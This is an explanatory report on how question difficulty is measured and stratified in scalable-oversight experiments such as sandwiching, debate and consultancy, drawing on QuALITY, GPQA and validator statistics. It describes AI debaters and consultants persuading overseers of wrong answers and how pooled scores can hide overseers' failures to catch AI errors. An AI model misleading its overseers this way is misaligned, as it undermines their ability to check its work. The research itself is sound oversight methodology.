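# Measuring question difficulty for stratified scoring of AI oversight experiments

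## What does question difficulty mean in an AI oversight experiment, and why score by it?

An AI oversight experiment tests whether a person or a weaker AI system can correctly judge a stronger AI system's answers. Researchers run these experiments because current training methods rely on human feedback, which loses its value once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The wider problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors is called scalable oversight. Most of these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know, and the results depend heavily on how hard those questions are.

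In this report, the overseer is the person or weaker AI whose judgments the researchers score, called the "judge" in many papers. An oversight protocol is the procedure that helps the overseer, such as a debate between two AI systems or an AI-written critique. The answer key lists the answers that count as correct. Unaided accuracy is how often overseers answer correctly without the protocol, and uplift is accuracy with the protocol minus unaided accuracy.

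*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent experiment of this kind. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. Each participant picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three turns each, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an uplift of 16 points. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one statement and the participant could question it. Accuracy in that condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. By design, about half of the participants began with a correct general belief about the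 topic and half with a mistaken one, so their unaided accuracy depends on who was tested as well as on the questions.

### Sandwiching

An AI oversight experiment is informative only if the overseers need help and someone can check the result. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, meets both conditions by using a task on which the model is more capable than the overseers but less capable than experts. The overseers try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the results only at the end. This puts the overseers in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system that outperformed the best experts, except that in the experiment the experts can find the overseers' mistakes.

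*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was the first test of the proposal, in simplified form. Existing answer keys replaced the experts, and the overseers could only chat with the model, a now outdated 52-billion-parameter assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of high-school to professional-level exam questions, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. The overseers had five minutes for each QuALITY question. On MMLU, they scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model alone scored 66% with the best prompting and experts were estimated to score 90%. The corresponding figures on QuALITY were 49%, 77%, 67% and 94%. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to non-experts who steer a model as it writes a software requirements document.

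The sandwich ordering compares average scores, though. Under plain prompting, the 2022 model scored 57% on MMLU, the same as the unaided overseers, so even the average ordering depended on how the researchers prompted the model. A question set can also satisfy the ordering overall while many of its questions violate it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority answers of three human raters with those of AI models on 3,957 safety-related questions. The humans were right on 62.5% and the model Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often missed different questions. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%.

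### Hard for whom, and under what conditions

The 2022 experiment also shows that a question's difficulty depends largely on who answers it and what they have available, so a claim that a question is hard should specify both. Each task began with five participants, and on each task one of the five scored far higher without the model than the rest did (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues dropped both people from the results because sandwiching assumes that overseers need the model. Conditions matter too. The published figure of 94% on QuALITY comes from readers without a time limit, while the experiment used a five-minute limit to make the task hard. The two groups were also made up of different readers, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap.

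In this literature, "difficulty" refers to at least four quantities, and it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about another.

Unaided difficulty is how often overseers answer incorrectly without the protocol. It limits how much a protocol can help, since overseers who are right 95% of the time on their own can improve by at most five points. Expert difficulty is how often people with the right training answer incorrectly. It bears on the answer key, which is doubtful for questions on which experts disagree. AI difficulty is how often the stronger system answers incorrectly, so it determines which questions give the overseer any errors to catch.

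Checking difficulty is how hard it is to tell whether an answer is right once somebody has given an argument for it. Finding the factors of a large number can take hours, but confirming them takes one multiplication. Oversight protocols depend on many other questions also being easier to check than to answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that protocols that break a task into parts are useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. The paper describes it as an open question whether research tasks in AI alignment meet that condition.

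One question from the 2022 transcripts, about which form of leadership produced the most work in an experiment that Lewin, Lippitt and White published in 1939, ranks differently on these scales. The options are laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, and a mix of laissez-faire and democratic, and the keyed answer is "authoritarian". A social psychologist who has taught the study only has to recall the answer, so expert difficulty is presumably low. A layperson can only guess, and may well guess "democratic" because it is more appealing. The 2022 assistant got the question wrong. A current model might get it right, which would lower the AI difficulty without changing the question's rank on the other scales.

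Checking difficulty depended on the argument that the overseer received. The participant put the options to the assistant one at a time, as true-or-false statements. In one reply, the assistant rated democratic leadership the most productive. In another, it rated a "participative" style above both the authoritarian and the democratic one. The participant could have noticed this contradiction, but the assistant wrote fluently about autonomy and motivation in both replies, and the participant chose "democratic". One quoted sentence from the 1939 report would probably have let the participant settle the question in seconds.

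Larger data sets show the same divergence. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six data sets by how thousands of language models answered them. This ranking was only weakly related to most human-based indicators of difficulty, such as school grade. But those indicators are labels and text features, and nobody had counted how many people failed each question. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, did have human answers. AI models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.

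### What a pooled score hides

A pooled score is the accuracy over all the questions in a set. Suppose an overseer is right on 90% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. On a set that is 80% easy, the pooled score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 = 83%. On a set that is 20% easy, it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 55 = 62%. The overseer is the same in both cases, so the 21-point difference comes from the choice of questions. A reader who compared the two scores across papers would wrongly attribute the difference to the protocol or the model.

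Uplift also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. If a protocol raises accuracy on hard questions from 55% to 65% and does nothing for easy ones, the uplift is 2 points on the mostly easy set and 8 points on the mostly hard one. The experiment on the mostly easy set might well be published as a null result. A similar effect may explain real disagreements between studies. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as overseers and found that debate generally beat direct answering on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article. On tasks without that gap in information, the benefit was small or absent.

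The mix of easy and hard questions can also differ between conditions within a single study. Bowman and colleagues drew separate random samples of 100 questions each for the unaided and aided conditions. If half of all the questions were hard, the hard share of two such samples would typically differ by about 7 percentage points. With the accuracies in the example above, that difference would shift the score by about 2.5 points. This is small compared with their uplifts of 18 and 28 points, but it would matter in an experiment measuring a three-point uplift.

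Unlike random sampling, selection by the AI introduces error in a particular direction. Kenton and colleagues ran consultancy in two ways, with the consultant either assigned an answer or free to argue for its own choice. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, overseers did worse if the consultant had chosen that answer itself. The researchers hypothesize that the questions a consultant gets wrong when it chooses are harder than average, whereas answers are assigned regardless of difficulty. If they are right, part of the apparent effect of the protocol comes from which questions end up in the comparison.

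Pooled accuracy can also hide opposite effects on different questions. Shi and colleagues tested one form of help that showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Pooled human accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet had answered wrongly, and rose by 7.3 points on those it had answered correctly. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the questions, so the loss and the gain nearly offset each other. With a second method, which split each task into subtasks, pooled accuracy rose to 64.5%, while accuracy on the questions that its AI comparator got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers compare conditions and do not claim to have identified causal effects. Still, a reader who saw only the pooled figures would think the second method was a modest success, even though accuracy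 fell on the questions that matter for oversight, which are the ones the AI gets wrong.

The extreme case is an overseer who believes whatever the AI claims. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that such an overseer would do very well on pooled accuracy, because current models mostly choose the true answer when they are free to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time in their sample of school mathematics problems, so the overseer would score above 90% on that sample while catching none of the errors. They propose a metric that instead compares how well an AI does when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. Scoring the questions the AI gets right separately from those it gets wrong would also reveal the problem, since this overseer would score 100% on the first group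 and 0% on the second.

The same problem arose earlier in medicine, with diagnostic tests in place of overseers and patients in place of questions. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) found that many tests had seemed promising but later proved valueless, partly because they had been studied in too narrow a range of patients. The change in a test's accuracy with the mix of patients is now called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test, which would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy.

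### What a difficulty measure has to do

The usual remedy is to sort the questions into strata, groups of similar measured difficulty, and score each stratum separately. Nobody can observe difficulty directly, so researchers use a difficulty proxy, an observable quantity such as the share of non-experts who answer a question correctly. A useful proxy must rank the questions correctly by their difficulty for the overseer being tested, under the test conditions. Ranking by GPT-5.6 Sol's errors alone would have put many of those 43 Dutch puzzles in an "easy" stratum, even though all three human judgments on them were wrong.

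The proxy also has to be precise enough to sort by, because a noisy one mixes easy and hard questions within each stratum, which stratifying was meant to prevent. The overseer in the earlier example is right on 90% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, a gap of 35 points. If a set has equal numbers of each and the proxy puts a fifth of each kind in the wrong stratum, the "easy" stratum is 80% easy questions and the "hard" stratum is 20% easy questions. The overseer then scores 83% and 62%, the same two figures as before, and the measured gap shrinks to 21 points.

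Finally, the proxy must be independent of the judgments that the researchers score. For example, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two AI judges, JEV and GPT-6, on 9,350 items and measures each item's difficulty by how many of 13 other AI judges got it wrong. The gap between JEV and GPT-6 was at middle difficulty, and accuracy per benchmark had hidden it. If the study had used JEV's and GPT-6's own errors to measure difficulty, the measure would have been circular, because their lucky and unlucky answers would have helped determine which items counted as hard.

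## How were the question sets used in oversight experiments checked and sorted by difficulty?

Several of the best-known oversight experiments take their questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set introduced above, or from GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. While building each set, researchers paid people, called validators, to attempt every question. A question probably had a clear answer if validators with enough time or training agreed on one, and it was probably hard if validators without those advantages got it wrong.

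### QuALITY

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted multiple-choice questions that people could not reliably answer by skimming. They chose texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of public-domain books. They hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Writers earned bonuses for questions that careful readers answered correctly and hurried readers did not.

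Every question then went through speed validation, which tests difficulty. Five validators from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, attempted each question. They first read the question and the options without the text, then pressed a button to see the text for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for keywords. After the text disappeared, they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. The questions came in batches of ten, all about different texts. Nine came from the writers, and the researchers added the tenth to check that validators were making an effort. Validators earned a bonus of $0.20 for each right answer. The bonus averaged $1.03 per batch, so they got about five of the ten right, compared with the two or three they would have gotten by guessing.

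Untimed validation tests whether a question has a single correct answer. Validators read the whole text and answered all 20 of its questions without a time limit. Each question in the training set had three untimed validators, and each question in the development and test sets had five. After each question, the validators judged whether it was answerable and unambiguous, how much of the text a reader needs to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting (the "best distractor").

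The answer key is the option that the majority of untimed validators chose. Pang and colleagues kept a question if one option won more than half of the votes and most validators rated the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) passed. A question counts as HARD if most of its speed validators got it wrong (at least three, if there were five) and EASY otherwise. Overall, 49.9% of the questions are HARD, but the share is 54.7% for the Gutenberg stories, 40.0% for articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 26.2% for the other nonfiction. An experimenter who uses only the Gutenberg stories therefore starts with a harder mix.

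This design uses one set of answers to measure difficulty and another to set the answer key. But the untimed validators' majority vote can't show how accurate careful readers are, because it defines the key and would score 100% however bad the questions were. Even a question with no defensible answer would count as correctly answered if enough validators happened to pick the same option.

Pang and colleagues instead had three new readers answer each of 367 questions from 20 texts, and kept these readers' answers out of the answer key. They don't explain this choice, but it meant that the new readers could disagree with the key. The new readers' majority vote was correct on 93.5% of the questions overall, 89.1% of the HARD ones and 97.0% of the EASY ones. A single reader would probably score somewhat lower, so an overseer working alone shouldn't necessarily be expected to reach 93.5%, even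 with the full text and unlimited time.

The HARD label also reflects something besides time pressure, since the new readers had no time limit and missed 10.9% of the HARD questions but only 3.0% of the EASY ones. Flawed questions may explain some of the gap, because the original untimed validators were slightly less likely to rate a HARD question as answerable and unambiguous (92.8%, against 95.1% for EASY ones).

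The rating of how much text a reader needs is a weak second proxy for difficulty because it barely separates HARD questions from EASY ones. A question that draws on most of a story should be harder than one that a single sentence settles, but validators judged that a question needed at least a third of the text 26.1% of the time for HARD questions and 21.7% of the time for EASY ones. They also agreed little on this rating. Median Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.71 for the answers, 0.21 for the best distractor and 0.12 for the amount of text needed. Two of the debate experiments described below relied on both the distractor and text ratings.

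### GPQA

GPQA tests a question's difficulty on people who lack training in the subject, rather than people who lack time. David Rein, its first author, describes the procedure in a post for New York University. An expert writes a question, and a second expert in the same field tries to answer it. The writer can then revise the question once before a third expert tries it. Three non-experts with web access also try each question.

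The writers revised each question only once, so they could not act on anything the last expert noticed. In an example from Rein, the first expert validator got a quantum computing question wrong, blamed their own carelessness and praised the question. The second pointed out that the question described quantum states in mathematical terms that apply only to quantum channels, the processes that change those states, but the faulty wording stayed in the set.

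The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein's rough breakdown of the time spent on each question comes to two hours: 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each of the two expert validators and 20 for each of the three non-experts. In practice, the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, which Rein attributes to their interest and to large bonuses for correct answers. This extra time makes the difficulty measure more credible, since a wrong answer from someone who gave up after a minute would be little evidence that the question was hard.

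The whole GPQA set cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the main set as 448 questions, which works out at about $270 per question. QuALITY cost $9.10 per question, including the cost of discarded questions. At GPQA's prices, adding even a few more validators to each question would be expensive.

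The extended set, one of three versions of GPQA, contains every question the writers submitted. On this set, the expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Rein's team read all of their responses and found that, in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The other disagreements may reflect flawed questions or mistakes the experts didn't recognize.

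GPQA's main set has 448 questions, and its strictest version, Diamond, has 198. For a question to be included in Diamond, both experts must have answered it correctly, or one must have answered correctly while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. At most one of the three non-experts can have answered it correctly. Zollicoffer and colleagues give the non-experts' accuracy on GPQA as 34%, even with web access. The same non-experts cannot have scored above one third on Diamond, because their answers were used to select its questions, but a new group could score higher.

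Diamond is no longer hard for the best AI models. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, an organization that tests AI models, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 1, 2026, or about nine errors in 198 questions. By then, Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. If such a model chose its own answers in an experiment, overseers would have very few mistakes to catch, even though the questions are as hard for laypeople as before. Debates with assigned sides avoid this problem because one debater has to defend a wrong answer whatever the model believes.

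### Newer question sets

Experts can also check a question without attempting it. For the expert-level science problems in *FrontierScience* (2026), reviewers read each question together with its answer and an explanation. If the writer and a reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or discard the question. The team selected 100 of more than 500 olympiad-style problems and 60 of more than 200 research problems for public release.

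A review of this kind can catch wrong answers and violations of the guidelines. But it doesn't show how many experts would have found the answer on their own, because reviewers don't have to solve the problems themselves. To sort these problems by human difficulty, researchers would have to recruit people to attempt them.

*SuperGPQA* (2025) covers 285 graduate disciplines. Experts select the sources, students at Chinese universities turn the raw material into candidate questions, and people and language models together pick out the difficult and reliable ones. Because models help select the questions, "difficult" probably means, in part, difficult for AI.

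Neither project is an oversight experiment. The comparison of the AI judges JEV and GPT-6 comes closer because it records a difficulty score for each item. However, those scores are based on other AI judges' errors and don't measure how hard the items are for people.

### Which questions the experiments used

Oversight researchers rarely use a question set unchanged. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited human debaters, many from a university debate team, to argue about QuALITY stories that the overseer had not read. The debaters could show the overseer short quotes. Overseers were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which they heard from only one side.

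The researchers used only the Gutenberg stories, so that overseers couldn't rely on what they already knew. From these, they took HARD questions that every untimed validator had answered correctly. They kept only the questions that validators had rated as needing more than a sentence or two of context, because a debater could settle the others with a single quote. They then cut the four answer options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor.

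With a median alpha of 0.12, the context rating is a weak basis for this filter. One validator's rating is a poor predictor of another's, and combining three or five ratings only partly solves the problem. But the filter probably removed few questions, since validators rated about 81% of HARD questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two. The noise therefore matters less for the overall result than it would if the rating were used to divide questions into strata.

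Requiring every untimed validator to be right also sets a stricter test for questions with more validators. Michael and colleagues drew 59% of their questions from the training portion, which had three untimed validators per question, and 41% from the development portion, which had five. If 85% of careful readers would answer a question correctly, and their answers are independent, three out of three will be right about 61% of the time, and five out of five about 44% of the time.

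Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Human overseers were right 88% of the time after debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two options. The researchers also used Gutenberg stories, and a question had to meet five conditions:

1. All untimed validators chose the correct answer.
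2. Fewer than half of the speed validators chose it.
3. All untimed validators rated the question answerable and unambiguous.
4. The average context rating was at least 1.5.
5. The writer's intended answer matched the answer key.

The fourth condition is lenient. If the four rating levels are scored 1 to 4, ratings of 1, 1 and 3 average 1.67, so a question could pass even though two of its three validators thought a sentence or two would be enough to answer it.

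For the experiments with human overseers, Khan and colleagues also reviewed each question by hand and removed those that didn't work with two options, such as questions where one option was "all of the above". Each story could supply only one question, because people remember stories. This left 200 usable questions, 47 of them for the final test. Experiments with AI overseers could reuse stories, and used 400 questions from QuALITY's training portion and 291 from its development portion, a third of the 873 HARD questions about Gutenberg stories in the development portion.

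Kenton and colleagues reused Khan and colleagues' 400 training questions for their QuALITY task. For GPQA, they used the full set rather than Diamond and applied no difficulty filter. They reduced each question to the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, which will often be less tempting than the best distractor. They also built a second GPQA task in which the debaters, but not the overseer, could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The explanation makes the questions much easier for the debaters, so the two tasks differ in AI difficulty despite sharing a question set.

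Each of the nine tasks used a sample of 128 questions, which is small for scoring by difficulty. If researchers split it into two strata of 64, the accuracy in each would have a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points, which is larger than many of the effects they might hope to detect.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which difficulty depended only on the choice of data set. Five people with no programming experience read a short program and an input, then decided which of two outputs the program would produce. An AI model had generated the wrong output. Each pilot used four questions and had ten debates and ten consultancies.

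The first pilot used programming problems from the HumanEval collection. The overseers were right in all ten consultancies, and the researchers decided they needed harder questions. The second pilot used "interview"-level problems from another collection, APPS, and the overseers were right in nine of ten consultancies. Debate accuracy was eight out of ten in both pilots. But the researchers had also replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus and changed the prompts, so comparing the pilots doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Ten judgments per condition were also too few to detect a modest effect.

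The first pilot also shows why a label for a whole data set is a poor substitute for a difficulty score for each question. Both of the wrong debate judgments concerned the same program, which appears to convert a number to another base. The input asked for 8 in base 3, and the options were 22 and 222. As printed in the post, the program subtracts where a working converter would divide, so it returns 222. But a debater defending 22 could truthfully point out that 8 is 22 in base 3. That may have made this question unusually hard to judge, although it came from the supposedly easy collection.

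The table compares the rules in these experiments.

| Experiment | Source of questions | Rule for difficulty | Check on the correct answer | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | QuALITY, Gutenberg stories | HARD; needs more than a sentence or two of context | All untimed validators right | Best distractor |
| Khan and colleagues | QuALITY, Gutenberg stories | Fewer than half of speed validators right; average context rating of at least 1.5 | All untimed validators right and agreed that the question is answerable; writer's answer matches the key | Best distractor |
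| Kenton and colleagues, QuALITY task | Khan and colleagues' 400 training questions | Same as Khan and colleagues | Same as Khan and colleagues | Same as Khan and colleagues |
| Kenton and colleagues, GPQA tasks | Full GPQA set | None | No additional check | Random wrong option |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | HumanEval, then APPS | Choice of data set only | Output from the data set's own test case | Output written by GPT-4 |

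### What the filters mean for scoring by difficulty

The two experiments that filtered QuALITY most carefully kept only HARD questions. This is a reasonable way to build a demanding test, but without EASY questions for comparison, the results can't show whether debate helps more on hard questions than on easy ones. Researchers could still subdivide the HARD questions by whether zero, one or two of the five speed validators answered correctly, although a difference of one answer is an unreliable basis for sorting.

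The HARD label also describes difficulty under conditions that the overseers didn't face. Speed validators saw the text for 40 seconds and chose among four options, while the overseers in these debates saw only quotes from the text and chose between two. Some questions may have been labeled HARD because of a tempting wrong option that the researchers then removed, especially since validators often disagreed about which distractor was best.

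Before a debate began, the questions were about equally hard for most overseers. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the overseer's initial probability for either answer was between 45% and 55%. In that setting, the HARD label can't indicate much about how hard a question is to answer unaided, but it may indicate more about how hard an answer is to check. If a hurried reader can find the answer by searching for a keyword, a debater can probably find a quote that shows which answer is right. An experiment would have to include EASY questions to test this.

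Khan and colleagues measured unaided accuracy more directly. Their overseers made 480 judgments on 24 questions, 20 per question, without reading any arguments. They were right 60% of the time, which suggests that people could guess some of the answers from the wording alone. Twenty judgments from the relevant kind of overseer, choosing between the same two options, are a much better guide to a question's unaided difficulty than five answers from people who briefly saw the text. But they are expensive to collect, and the baseline covered only about half as many questions as the final test.

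Requiring all untimed validators to be right protects the answer key by removing questions on which careful readers disagree, but it also limits the experiments to questions with unusually clear answers. Khan and colleagues expected careful readers to score at least 89% on the questions they selected, the figure Pang and colleagues reported for HARD questions. Overseers may find contested questions harder to judge, but these experiments provide no evidence about such questions.

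Researchers also selected for questions on which the AI could make a plausible case for either side, a property that neither speed validation nor GPQA's non-expert test measures. Khan and colleagues tried debates on GPQA and found that the debaters lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively. On sets such as MMLU, by contrast, a debater assigned the wrong answer often conceded or admitted its errors, which made the overseer's task trivial. Both problems appeared in the code pilots, where models argued poorly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on hard ones. QuALITY suited the debate experiments partly because a long story usually contains quotes that seem to support a wrong answer.

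## How well do a few non-experts measure a question's difficulty?

Researchers who use non-expert accuracy as a difficulty proxy want to know a question's true accuracy, which is the share of a large group of similar people who would answer it correctly under the same conditions. Testing a large group on every question would be too expensive, so QuALITY uses five speed validators per question and GPQA uses three non-experts. If a question's true accuracy is 50%, the score from five validators has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and the score from three has a standard error of 29.

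### How often a small group mislabels a question

QuALITY labels a question HARD if at most two of its five speed validators answer correctly. Suppose a question has a true accuracy of 70% and the validators answer independently. The chances of zero, one and two correct answers are then 0.2%, 2.8% and 13.2%, so this fairly easy question gets the HARD label 16% of the time. Conversely, a question that everyone answers at chance, which is 25% with four options, gets three or more correct answers, and therefore the EASY label, 10% of the time.

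GPQA's Diamond set includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so it in effect labels a question hard when a majority of the three get it wrong. This rule would label the question that 70% of non-experts answer correctly as hard 22% of the time, and the question they answer at chance level as easy 16% of the time. The table gives the chance that a majority rule labels a question hard.

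| True accuracy | Three validators | Five validators | Fifteen validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| 60% | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| 70% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
| 90% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |

Fifteen validators rarely make a gross error, but they still mislabel a 60% question about one time in five.

Chance alone can also make equally hard questions look different. If non-experts had a 34% chance of answering each GPQA question correctly, which is their average accuracy, three validators would give no correct answers on 29% of the questions, one on 44%, two on 23% and three on 4%. Diamond's rule would then reject 27% of the questions as too easy. The real questions surely differ in difficulty, but a single validator score can't separate those differences from luck.

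These calculations assume that each question gets its own random draw of validators. If one strong group handles all the chemistry questions and a weaker group handles the physics, chemistry will look easier than it is, and adding more questions won't fix this.

Practice causes a similar problem. The speed validators' accuracy rose from 39.5% in QuALITY's first round to 58.4% in its last, probably because they had found better ways to search the text, as Pang and colleagues suggest. A question answered at the average rate would have gotten the HARD label 69% of the time in the first round and 35% of the time in the last. The effect of practice may be even larger, since the writers were earning bonuses for hard questions and may have improved too. In a similar task with a 90-second limit, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found a gain of only about 4 points between people's first ten tasks and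 their last ten (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning questions to rounds at random, or by comparing each question with others from the same round.

### Guessing and the number of options

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a share K of people know the answer and the rest guess blindly among m options, accuracy is K + (1 − K)/m. Solving for K gives

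K = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

For GPQA's non-experts, this is (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75, or 12%. For QuALITY's speed validators, who scored 48.2% on the writers' questions, it is 31%. The second figure may be slightly low because Pang and colleagues scored blank answers as wrong, while the calculation assumes that everyone who didn't know the answer guessed.

The correction depends heavily on the assumption of blind guessing. If everyone who didn't know the answer to a GPQA question could rule out one wrong option, they would guess right a third of the time, and a score of 34% would mean that only 1% knew the answer. A tempting wrong option, by contrast, can lower their chance of guessing right to below 25%. The corrected figure is therefore better for comparing question formats than for estimating how many people know the answer to a particular question.

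The number of answer options matters because many oversight experiments reduce four options to two. If 12% of people know the answer and the rest guess at random, accuracy is 34% with four options and 56% with two. The increase comes entirely from guessing, so subtracting the four-option score from an overseer's two-option score would overstate the uplift by 22 points.

A question's difficulty also depends on which wrong option the experimenters keep when they cut it from four options to two. Suppose 40% of people answer the four-option version correctly. If 20% know the answer and the rest guess blindly, 60% will be right with two options. But if everyone who got it wrong chose the same distractor, and the experimenters keep that distractor, accuracy may stay at 40%. Two questions with the same validator score can therefore differ in accuracy by 20 points in the experiment.

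Votes for each option would reveal the difference, and Parrish and colleagues used such votes to choose which wrong option to use in their experiment. They kept a distractor if at least three of five time-limited readers chose it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole text named it the best distractor. This probably preserved much of the difficulty, although the first test is noisy too. An option that attracts 40% of readers has a 32% chance of getting at least three of the five votes.

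A majority rule makes little sense for questions with two options. If no validator knows the answer, each is right half the time by guessing, so half the time a majority is right and the question counts as easy, whether there are three validators or fifteen. Researchers who validate two-option questions need a higher cut-off or, better, an estimate of accuracy instead of a label.

On some question sets, guessing rarely succeeds. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared biology novices with and without access to AI models. Several of their tests asked people to identify every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Someone who marks each statement at random gets the whole list right at most about 6% of the time. But someone who misjudges one statement out of ten scores the same as someone who knows nothing, so Zhang and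 colleagues also counted how many changes would turn each answer into the correct one.

### How many validators are enough

Three out of three validators answering correctly doesn't mean that everyone would. A better estimate combines the validators' score with what the rest of the question set suggests about a typical question. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to do this. It assumes that true accuracy varies between questions according to a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and that validators' answers to each question are independent. If k of n validators are right, the estimate of the question's true accuracy is

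(a + k) / (a + b + n).

This is called a shrunken estimate because it lies closer to the set's average, a/(a + b), than the raw share k/n does. The parameters act like a + b extra validators, of whom a were right. With a = b = 2, true accuracies average 50% and have a standard deviation of 22 points. The estimated accuracy is then 5/7, or 71%, for a question that all three validators got right and 2/7, or 29%, for one that all three got wrong. With five validators, these estimates are 78% and 22%.

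The same model gives the reliability of the scores, the share of their variation that reflects real differences between questions. The variance of true accuracy is ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)], and the average variance from sampling n validators is ab / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)n]. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

reliability = n / (n + a + b).

With a = b = 2, reliability is 0.43 with three validators and 0.56 with five. Reaching 0.8, a common target for a usable score, takes 16 validators, or 4(a + b) in general.

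Researchers can estimate the parameters a and b from the data. Suppose the average score from three validators is 50%, and the scores have a variance of 0.117 across questions. If all questions were equally hard, the variance would be 0.25/3 = 0.083, so the observed variance is 1.4 times as large. Under the beta-binomial model, this ratio equals 1 + (n − 1)/(a + b + 1), so a + b is 4. Researchers can do this for any question set that includes individual validator answers, and they can report the reliability next to the difficulty scores.

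Reliability depends on the question set as well as on the number of validators. If a set averages 34% and the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22, a + b is about 10. Three validators then have a reliability of only 0.23, and it takes about forty to reach 0.8. Filtering lowers reliability because it removes much of the real variation but leaves the sampling noise. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to subdivide QuALITY's HARD questions by how many speed validators answered correctly.

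Larger samples are rare. Khan and colleagues collected 20 unaided judgments per question for their baseline, which would give a reliability of 0.83 with a = b = 2, but they did so for only 24 questions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses language data with labels from 100 people per item, enough for a reliability of 0.96 under the same assumptions. Most of those items ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Having 100 people label a short item like this costs far less than having each of them spend half an hour on a GPQA question.

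### What measurement error does to strata

In the earlier example of a noisy proxy, a fifth of the questions in each stratum didn't belong there, so a true gap of 35 points appeared as 21. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two strata's misplaced shares. Here the multiplier is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. If 10% of one stratum and 40% of the other were misplaced, it would be 0.5.

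A small panel can realistically place 80% of questions correctly, as in that example. With a = b = 2 and a cut at 50%, a majority vote of three validators places 75% of questions on the correct side, and a majority vote of five places 79%. Even fifteen validators place only 86% correctly, because many questions lie close to the cut.

Still, the multiplier of 0.6 is too low for questions like these. It is based on the assumption that there are only two kinds of question, so every misplaced question is badly misplaced. If difficulty varies continuously, most misplaced questions are near the cut and reduce the gap between strata less. In the same example, questions truly above 50% have a mean of 69% and those truly below 50% have a mean of 31%, a gap of 37.5 points. Sorting by a majority of five gives strata with true means of 64% and 36%, which reduces the gap to 29 points, about three quarters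 of its real size.

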